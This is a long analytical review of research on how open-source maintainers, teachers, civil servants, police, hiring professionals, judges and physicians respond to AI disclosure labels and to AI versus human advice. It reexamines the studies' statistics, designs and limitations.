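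Disclosures vary a lot in what reviewers can learn from them. Projects most often ask for disclosure in the pull request's description, but some want it in the commit message, where reviewers are probably more likely to miss it. Of the 122 specific items that projects asked contributors to disclose, 56 were a description of how they used AI and 40 were the name of the tool. Only 16 were the extent of AI's contribution, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs to know. Some projects require disclosure only when AI's share was "significant" or "meaningful" and leave contributors to decide what that means.

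Projects enforce the rules mainly by spending little time on suspect contributions. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects pull requests that it suspects contain undisclosed AI work. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work in the policies. Of these, 91 called for closing pull requests with little or no review, and 39 called for banning or blocking users. In these projects, a reviewer who suspects careless AI use will often read less of the code.

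### What happens to disclosed work

Researchers know little about how many contributors follow disclosure rules. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, leaves for future work how often contributors hide AI use and whether mandatory disclosure biases maintainers against some contributions. Voluntary disclosure was rare at first. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined more than 250,000 repositories and found explicit mentions of AI use in only 156 repositories, with 1,292 mentions in total.

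The most direct evidence on how people respond comes from *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), a study of 14,300 commits from 7,393 established repositories. In 29.5% of the commits, the developer explicitly credited an AI tool with some of the work. These commits received 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, and the tone of the comments stayed neutral. Kraishan interprets this as curiosity rather than hostility. The choice of tool predicted how people received a commit 20 to 30 times better than explicit credit did.

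Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for terms such as "copilot", "chatgpt" and "ai generated", so most of the commits without explicit credit also mentioned AI. (This is also why 95.2% of the commits involved AI, a figure that doesn't measure how common AI use is on GitHub.) The study therefore compares clear credit with vaguer mentions. Evaluating a disclosure rule requires comparing how reviewers treat disclosed contributions with how they treat ones that don't mention AI at all, and that gap could be larger.

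Other studies of project records also find more discussion. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that projects with AI policies had more disclosure and more extensive exchanges during review. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The analysis grouped code by who wrote it, not by what reviewers had been told about it.

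Reviewers report a much bigger change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, most practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. They were also twice as likely to pause a review of AI-authored code because it was unclear who would take responsibility for it (29.3% against 14.6%).

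The survey's questions may explain part of the gap between its results and the records. Respondents answered matched questions about human and AI work, which encourages them to describe a difference. The survey defined AI-authored requests as ones that AI had substantially produced, but many real disclosures cover much less, such as help with a single function. Reviewers may also misjudge how strictly they apply their own standards, as the eye-tracking experiment with practitioners suggested.

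### Why the records can't isolate the label

The extra questions that Kraishan found could be a response to the code rather than to the credit. Developers explicitly credited Claude in 80.5% of the commits where they used it, and Copilot in 9.0%. Much of this difference may be unrelated to honesty because, as Hora and colleagues point out, some coding agents name themselves as co-author by default. An agent that adds this credit may also have written the entire change, whereas a tool that completes lines as the programmer types adds no credit and may have written very little. Commits with explicit credit could therefore contain more AI-written code, or more code overall.

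Differences in commit size alone could easily produce Kraishan's result. Suppose reviewers leave two comments on every small change and four on every large one, regardless of who or what wrote it. If 40% of the commits that don't credit AI are large, they average 2.8 comments. If 70% of the commits that do credit AI are large, they average 3.4, which is 21% more. This matches the difference in the study, even though the label has no effect in this example. A researcher can adjust for size, but it is much harder to adjust for how well the author understood the code.

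Selection could just as easily hide a real effect of disclosure on how carefully reviewers check code. Conscientious contributors are probably more likely both to disclose AI use and to test their code, which leaves reviewers with less to ask about. The worst contributions may come from people who hide their AI use, especially if they expect disclosure to damage their reputation. Reviewers also often guess whether AI was used, and a maintainer who suspects it may treat an undisclosed pull request the same as a disclosed one, or worse.

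Scrutiny may sometimes come before disclosure. A reviewer who finds something odd might ask whether the contributor used AI, and the contributor might then add a note to the pull request's description. Someone who later sees the note and the long discussion could wrongly conclude that the disclosure prompted the scrutiny.

The link between policies and longer reviews has similar problems. Projects are likely to adopt a policy when AI contributions are already causing trouble, and its other rules take effect along with the disclosure requirement. A comparison of reviews at Ghostty before and after January 2026 would also include the effects of bans and automatic closures. Reviewers' workload changes too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that pushed its developers to produce more with AI, found that the share of pull requests with any human review fell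 to 68%. Reviews that simply approved a change grew faster than substantive ones. If something similar happens in an open-source project, reviewers could give each change less attention as disclosures increase, even if every label makes them slightly more careful.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of how carefully maintainers check a change. A maintainer can read one closely and say nothing, or leave ten comments about its style and miss a security hole. When a project closes a pull request without reading it, there may be no comments to count.

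The coding tools' defaults might offer a better test. If an update stopped an agent from adding its co-author line, explicit credit to the AI would drop suddenly while the code and the people submitting it stayed much the same. If reviewers started asking fewer questions at the same time, that would be good evidence that the label had been prompting them. Researchers could then check whether those questions had helped by comparing how many bugs were later found in code merged before and after the update.

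## Teachers and civil servants given a wrong recommendation

In open-source records, contributions that disclose AI use also differ from the others in their code and their authors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) avoided this problem in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing teachers the same student work with the same wrong score and changing only who had supposedly awarded it. The 1,339 participants taught in ordinary day schools across Greece and averaged 20 years of experience. When the score was too low, the teachers' own marks were further from the right one if the label named an AI instead of a colleague. When the score was too high, the label made no clear difference.

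In this experiment, teachers had to check a score that somebody else had given to an exercise supposedly written by a student. The label applied to the score, not to the exercise. Many systems with a human in the loop also ask a person to check a judgment about the work.

### One exercise and a score of 5 out of 10

Each teacher saw one exercise in a subject close to their own, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. A list showed whether each of the student's five answers was correct. Next to it was a score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

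The suggested score was 5 in both versions, so the researchers could reverse the direction of the error without changing its size. Each correct answer was worth two points. In the harsh version, the list marked four of the five answers as correct, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested score was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the suggested score was three points too high.

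They measured how well each teacher did with the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 alone had a gap of 3. One who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who gave the full 8 had a gap of 0. A teacher who overshot and gave 10 had a gap of 2, the same as one who gave 6, because the measure ignores direction. (The results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with direction included.)

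| Suggested score of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline result is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger in the harsh version. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the colleague's gap of 1.38. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The adjustment accounts for each teacher's county, subject, experience, usual leniency and other characteristics. This is legitimate in a randomised experiment and usually makes the estimate more precise. The raw figure is well within the adjusted figure's margin of error, so a range of 7% to 36% is a fairer summary than 22%.

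If every teacher had either left the harsh score at 5 or corrected it fully to 8, the average gap with the colleague's recommendation would mean that 46% left the score alone. The extra 0.30 points from the label would raise this to 56%, so one more student in ten would have received an unfair grade.

Most of the error had nothing to do with the label. Even when a colleague had supposedly set the score, teachers' marks were well over a point off on average, although they had a list that gave them the answer. Their marks were even further off in the lenient version. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels, but they corrected them poorly under both. Some of this may be deliberate. A teacher can see that only one answer is right and still give a weak student 4 out of 10 as encouragement, and several teachers said in their survey comments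 that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when grading. The gap therefore measures distance from the checklist, which isn't always the same as failing to notice an error.

### How much depends on the direction of the error

The null result for lenient scores is weak, because its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes the 0.30-point effect that the researchers found for harsh scores. Treated as independent results, the harsh and lenient estimates differ by 0.41 points with a margin of error of about 0.55, which would not be enough to show that direction matters. The claim that deference depends on direction rests on a different test, in which Goulas and colleagues analyse all the teachers in a single model and report a statistically significant difference. That finding should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

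If the claim is right, testing human reviewers by planting errors in only one direction can give misleading results. A school that planted only inflated AI grades would conclude that its teachers treat the AI's grades like a colleague's, and would miss the problem with grades that are too low.

Because every suggested score was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the AI label made teachers worse at telling right scores from wrong ones or only less willing to overrule a score. Teachers corrected harsh scores more when these were labelled as a colleague's, but they might have overruled a colleague's correct scores more often too. Goulas and colleagues also didn't report how long teachers looked at the work under each label. The experiment measured how much teachers relied on the suggested scores, and they may have checked the list just as carefully in both groups.

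### Perceived ability and responsibility

After entering a grade, teachers rated whoever had set the original score on five qualities, from −5 to +5: good intentions, ability, how well they could understand the reasoning behind the score, responsibility and fairness. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to ask whether these perceptions could explain the effect of the label. The method splits an effect into two parts:

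total effect = (a × b) + direct effect

Here a is how much the AI label changes a perception, such as how capable the grader seems, and b is how strongly that perception predicts the grading fairness gap. The label's indirect effect through that perception is a × b, and its direct effect is the remainder.

For harsh scores, the indirect effect was 0.22 points through perceived ability and 0.14 points through perceived responsibility. Goulas and colleagues calculated these as 73% and 47% of the label's total effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because they were calculated separately and the ratings overlap, since a teacher who thinks a grader is able tends to think it responsible too. The other three perceptions had no significant indirect effect. For lenient scores, all five indirect effects were negative. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on every quality, and this was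 associated with more correction of its inflated marks.

The researchers explain the harsh case by saying that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, which made them more willing to let the score stand. But this contradicts the paper's report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If those ratings are right, a is negative, and a × b can be positive only if b is also negative. Teachers who thought less of the grader would then have left larger errors, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader they respect.

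Megalokonomou puts the explanation simply in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Older research, in which people judged harsh critics to be more intelligent, supports the idea. The ratings in this experiment suggest a slightly different explanation. Teachers rated a lenient colleague higher than a harsh one but rated the AI about the same either way, so harshness seems to have lowered the colleague's rating without raising the AI's.

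Even with consistent ratings, mediation analysis could only be suggestive here, because the researchers randomised the label but not the teachers' opinions of the grader. Something else about a teacher, such as being in a hurry, could lead to both a careless grade and a generous rating of the grader. Asking for the grade first kept the ratings from influencing it, but it also allowed teachers who had left the 5 alone to justify this by rating the grader highly. To find out whether perceived ability causes deference, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by telling some teachers that the system had a good record and others that it had a poor one. Goulas and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment themselves.

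### Which teachers deferred most

The label had its largest effects on harsh scores among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who described themselves as good with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's or doctoral degree (0.44). The effect on harsh scores was not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, those with only a first degree or those less sure of their technical skills. The label had no statistically significant effect on lenient scores in any of these groups.

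Monash Business School presents this as a warning that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. Goulas and colleagues say that some of the confidence intervals overlap and urge caution. The "low" technological literacy group also includes many people who consider themselves competent, since the median teacher rated their own literacy at 4 out of 5. The results do count against the assumption that familiarity with technology makes someone a better overseer.

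Teachers' stated views also did not predict the overall pattern. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5) and doubted that it would be ethical (−1.33), yet as a group they were influenced more by a harsh score from an AI than by one from a colleague. Pilots and programmers similarly did not act in line with what they said about machines.

### What one vignette per teacher can show

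Each teacher marked a single exercise by an imaginary student, in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. No real student lost marks, and nobody could ask the grader for reasons. Goulas and colleagues used the checklist to separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of grading, but real marking involves ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure. They note that these conditions could make teachers rely more on an AI or more on their own judgment.

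Each teacher also made only one decision, so none could learn from experience how reliable the system was. A teacher who marked 30 scripts with the same system would notice if it kept grading good work too low. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that seeing these errors would reduce the teacher's confidence in the system, perhaps quickly. The 22% figure is therefore best read as an estimate for the first script.

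The other important limitation is that every teacher saw either an AI label or a colleague label. No group saw the 5 without a source, so the study can't show whether naming an AI made teachers defer more or naming a colleague made them defer less. There was also no group that saw no suggested score, so the study can't show how much of the 1.38-point gap comes from the 5 itself. The same team has registered an experiment that would help, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025). It includes teachers who get no AI advice and varies how accurate the advice is, so it should show whether teachers can tell good advice from bad.

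### Advice that matches a stereotype

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

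Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, which in their design means that people deferred no more to a machine than to a person. This doesn't show that people resisted the wrong prediction, because a group that followed both sources blindly would have produced the same result. Skitka's flight simulator experiments instead compared people with and without a computer aid.

The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. It occurred with both human and algorithmic advice.

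Selective adherence can make a review process discriminatory even if the algorithm isn't. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low ratings to 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers overturn 60 of the first group's ratings and 40 of the second's, they halve the number of errors, but minority teachers are left with 60 wrong ratings and majority teachers with 40. A report that gave only the total number of corrections would show the improvement but not this disparity.

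In the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave a similar task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who also treated algorithmic and human advice alike but showed no selective adherence. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination.

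That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result they hadn't predicted, and no group of civil servants took the test before the scandal. Professional training, or a wish to look unprejudiced in a survey on a sensitive topic, could also explain the difference. The second experiment's result may also have been partly chance. These studies therefore provide one positive result for selective adherence among members of the public and one null result among officials, the people who would do the job.

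### Later tests with police, recruiters and judges

Later research has mostly studied related questions rather than repeating the comparison between algorithmic and human advice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether professionals prefer advice that agrees with their own judgment. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each, in which an AI recommended one of two positions for helping to seal off the area around a crime. The researchers had learned from interviews which position officers would normally choose. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the thieves to escape by motorway, so they would normally choose a position near it.

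Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the location they would expect. Their average trust in these recommendations was about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. For unexpected recommendations it was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Even the unexpected recommendations scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that officers only trust an AI that confirms what they already think. Trust was only loosely related to whether officers followed the AI. By the paper's estimates, the difference in trust between expected and unexpected advice would raise the odds that an officer followed the AI by about 10%, for example from a 70% chance to 72%.

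Preferring advice that fits one's experience also differs from selective adherence. If the officers are right about motorways, ignoring an AI that sends them elsewhere is good oversight. But an official acting on a prejudice would feel just as confident, and the experiment didn't establish which location was correct.

A larger experiment for the European Commission did include discriminatory advice. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The experiment also gave little sign that people use AI advice as cover for prejudice, because participants'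 choices reflected their own preferences as much with the AI as without it.

Evidence from courts is closer to selective adherence, though harder to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges who received algorithmic advice about sentencing. Race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. These were real sentencing decisions, but the judges knew things about each case that the algorithm did not, and some of these may be correlated with race. The research also didn't compare algorithmic advice with advice from a person, so it can't show whether judges would have treated a colleague's recommendation the same way.

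### Why the label mattered in Greece and not in the Netherlands

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The first Dutch experiment had only about 300 people per label and could have missed an effect as modest as the Greek one. It is less likely that three experiments with a total of 2,854 participants all missed it, although they measured adherence differently, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

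Whether the advice was favourable or unfavourable doesn't explain why the results differ either. In the Netherlands, selective adherence appeared when the advice was unfavourable, which is comparable to the harsh score in Greece. If people generally defer to strict machines, the Dutch participants should have followed the algorithm's negative predictions more than the expert's, but they didn't.

A better explanation may be that the two groups compared the machine with different kinds of people. Greek teachers compared the AI with a colleague of equal rank, whose marking they might feel entitled to correct. Dutch participants compared the algorithm with an expert. If people defer to an expert about as much as to an algorithm, but less to a colleague, that would explain both sets of results without any difference between the countries. Physicians have also reviewed advice attributed to an AI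 or to a human, and that human's standing matters for the same reason.

The tasks also differed. Greek teachers checked a mark against a list that showed whether it was right, and most people expect a computer to be good at adding up points. Dutch participants weighed a forecast about a person against other evidence, with no right answer available. This would explain a difference between the studies' results, but it fits poorly with the Greek subgroups, where the label had its largest effect on humanities teachers and no clear effect on science and mathematics teachers.

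Timing may also have played a part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc collected their data before ChatGPT was released, when an "algorithm" in the public sector meant a scoring formula, which the civil servants associated with a recent scandal. By the time of the Greek experiment, 48% of the teachers were using tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they may have been thinking of a different kind of machine and had a better opinion of it.

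*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), a trial by two members of the Greek team and a new colleague, could combine the two lines of research. Under the registered plan, teachers grade identical work under randomly assigned student names. Some teachers have no AI support, some have it, and some also have training in how to use it. The researchers scheduled the trial for January to July 2026. If the difference in grades between names grows when teachers have AI support, that would be evidence of selective adherence among professionals doing their own job.

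## Physicians given advice attributed to AI or to a colleague

If the human adviser's standing explains why the label mattered in Greece but not in the Netherlands, advice attributed to the same human adviser should affect different readers differently. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) allows a rough test of this. The researchers showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images, and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from an AI or from an experienced radiologist, who would be a peer to the first group but a specialist to the second.

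### Eight X-rays, two with wrong advice

Each physician reviewed eight cases online, each with a short clinical history and an X-ray they could enlarge. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which included a list of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong but plausible in the other two, which were chosen at random for each physician. Some physicians were told that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson". Both sources were described as having a record on par with experts in the field. The AI label therefore came with an endorsement, and its effect may differ from that of a plain "AI-generated" label.

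For each case, physicians rated the advice from 1 to 7 on four questions, such as how useful it was and how much they trusted its source. They then accepted the diagnosis or replaced it with their own.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when advice was wrong | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Change in rating when the label named an AI | −0.53 | −0.22 (not significant) |
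| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Effect of the label on correct diagnoses | Not significant | Not significant |

(Gaube and colleagues report the gaps between right and wrong advice. The percentages themselves follow from their counts of physicians who rejected both, one or neither of the wrong diagnoses.)

Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice and rejected it 40 percentage points more often. They rated advice attributed to AI about half a point lower, but were not significantly better at resisting its errors. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, but that seems unlikely. If rejections had risen in the same proportion, radiologists would have rejected the AI's advice about 20 points more often, which the experiment would probably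 have detected. The lower ratings seem to reflect an opinion about AI in general more than a judgment about the particular diagnosis.

The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Radiologists made about 138 decisions on wrong advice under each label, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points. The label's effect on the Greek teachers was smaller than that, so the experiment can't rule out that radiologists also defer more to an AI than to a peer. But it found no sign that Dr. Johnson's standing mattered.

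The study counted physicians as correct if they rejected a wrong diagnosis, whatever they wrote in its place, so "accuracy" measures whether they rejected wrong diagnoses and accepted right ones. Signal detection theory therefore applies, with d′ measuring how well they distinguished the two. Radiologists rejected 50% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The other physicians rejected 38% of wrong diagnoses and 25% of right ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.4. They overruled the adviser fairly often, but whether they did so depended little on whether the advice was wrong.

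The data give little reason to divide physicians into gullible and critical types. Gaube and colleagues describe some as consistently susceptible because 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses. But with only two wrong diagnoses per person, chance alone would produce almost the same figures. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both; the actual share was 28% for each.

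### A follow-up in which all the advice was right

Two years later the team reused the cases and labels in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. Every diagnosis in the advice was correct, and half of the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis.

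Physicians gave more correct diagnoses when the label attributed the advice to AI. On X-rays without arrows, their odds of being correct were 2.1 times as high as with the human label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). For a typical non-radiologist, this raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 85% to 92%. With arrows, the odds were only about 1.2 times as high. Averaged over both kinds of X-ray, the AI label raised accuracy by about four percentage points for non-radiologists and three for radiologists, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

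These results can't show that anyone checked more carefully. Because all the advice was right, a physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The AI label may have led physicians to examine the image and recognise that the advice was sound, or it may have made them more willing to accept whatever they read. That willingness would put patients at risk whenever the AI was wrong.

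The 2021 figures show how this could happen. Suppose an AI label makes non-radiologists more willing to agree, without changing their d′ of 0.4, so that they accept 80% of correct diagnoses instead of 75%. They would then reject about 32% of wrong diagnoses instead of 38%. An experiment that used only correct advice would measure the five-point gain but not the loss.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately used only correct advice, both to test an ideal system and because one or two errors in eight cases might have discredited the adviser. They expected participants would also have followed wrong advice.

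The lower ratings for AI disappeared in the follow-up. Physicians rated comparable AI advice at 5.28 and human advice at 5.26, compared with 4.96 and 5.28 in 2021. The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that the 2021 participants had seen the AI make mistakes and forgave it less than they forgave a person. This agrees with what Dietvorst and colleagues found when people watched a model make mistakes. However, the two studies used different samples of physicians, recruited two years apart, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would.

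### Breast screening and chatbots

Few newer experiments with clinicians have both varied the label and counted errors. The one that comes closest to doing both tested breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. The first reader was a commercial AI in half the cases and one of five radiologists in the other half. A separate randomisation determined whether the second reader was told which it was.

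Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they didn't. Disclosure also raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42% (95% confidence interval 14% to 78%). The second result is more informative because it also reflects cases where readers wrongly overturned a sound opinion.

This is the most encouraging result for disclosure in the medical experiments, but it may not be specific to AI. In their abstract, Sossavi and colleagues attribute it to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but their figures combine those cases with ones in which second readers learned that it was a colleague. They give no separate figures, so naming a colleague may have helped just as much. Only four people served as second readers, and they may have been unusually alert because cancer was far more common than in ordinary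 screening.

The researchers also found that, after accounting for whether the first opinion was right, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when the first reader was the AI. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of AI. But the AI's mistakes may instead have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

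Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. Seven of these dismissals happened when readers knew the source and six when they didn't, so the label can't be the main reason for them.

Figures from routine screening also suggest that radiologists discount AI. In a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, a panel of radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or a radiologist had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panel recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. The recalls therefore found about ten cancers for every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and about five for every 1,000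 flagged only by one radiologist.

*Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, in Radiology Business, quotes lead author Karen Dembrower and colleagues as saying that the problem is how people interpret the AI's findings. They may be right, but a panel that was good at telling which of the AI's flags were right would produce the same numbers. Only following up the women the panel didn't recall can show whether it dismissed more cancers.

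Studies of chatbots give mixed results on whether the perceived source of advice affects its ratings. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians gave chatbot answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed therapists couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's, but 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. That belief wasn't randomised, so therapists may have credited advice to an expert because they already liked it.

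Wrong AI advice still misleads many clinicians. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), most physicians gave more of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, reasoned less well about diagnoses when researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Primary care physicians did better in an experiment by Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, their accuracy held steady when a language model gave a persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis, but they deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before forming their own, and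 Gaube's physicians always saw the advice first.

None of these experiments attributed the same wrong advice to a colleague, so they don't show whether physicians would have resisted the error if it had come from a person.

The studies also differ in whether they measure what physicians would have done without advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), when the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, physicians' first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. Physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, so some of the physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided.

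### Too little weight on a good AI

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by giving AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

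The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. That person starts with the odds suggested by their own reading, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. This ratio is how many times more common such a prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum in which each source gets a weight of 1. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers was:

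log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its due. The researchers call this automation neglect.

The radiologists' second error was in how they calculated the likelihood ratio. A radiologist and an AI may both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologists behaved as if the prediction were independent of their own reading, and so counted the shared evidence twice.

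Two invented patients show how these errors work. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weight on the radiologist's own reading is rounded to 1.

The radiologist thinks patient A has a 40% chance of a lung condition, which is odds of 2 to 3. The AI gives a very low probability, and results that low are 12 times as common in patients without the condition as in patients with it. If the AI's result reflects something the radiologist missed, the odds should fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. But the radiologist gives the AI's result a weight of 0.26, which means dividing the odds by 12^0.26, or about 1.9. The estimate therefore falls only to 26%.

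For patient B, the radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it probably harmless and puts the chance of the condition at 10%. The AI then gives a middling prediction, which across all patients is 2.7 times as common in those with the condition as in those without it. The radiologist raises the estimate to nearly 13%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the estimate should stay at 10%. The right estimate might even be lower if the AI usually gives higher probabilities for shadows like this one, since a middling prediction would then be mildly reassuring.

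Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help with patient A but not with patient B. If the radiologist gave the AI full weight but still treated it as independent, the estimate for patient B would rise to 23%. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in their model, underweighting the AI cannot by itself make AI assistance harmful if radiologists weight their own reading properly. Double counting causes the harm, and underweighting the AI limits it.

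Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This counts against the simpler explanation that fear of a malpractice claim made them willing to raise an estimate after seeing the AI's but not to lower one.

The radiologists' opinions of the AI also don't explain why they gave its advice too little weight. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The mismatch ran the other way in Gaube's experiment, where radiologists rated AI lower than a colleague but followed it as much.

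Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be best to leave a case to either the AI or the radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. That conclusion depends on how these radiologists used one image classifier published in 2019, and may not apply to current systems. The experiment compared AI advice with no advice, rather than with a colleague's. Radiologists might double-count a colleague's opinion in the same way, so the two errors are not necessarily reactions to an AI label.

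### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

The radiologist in the example trusts the AI equally in both cases, but moves too little towards its good advice about patient A and too far towards its useless advice about patient B. This happens to anyone who moves part of the way towards every piece of advice, whether it is right or wrong.

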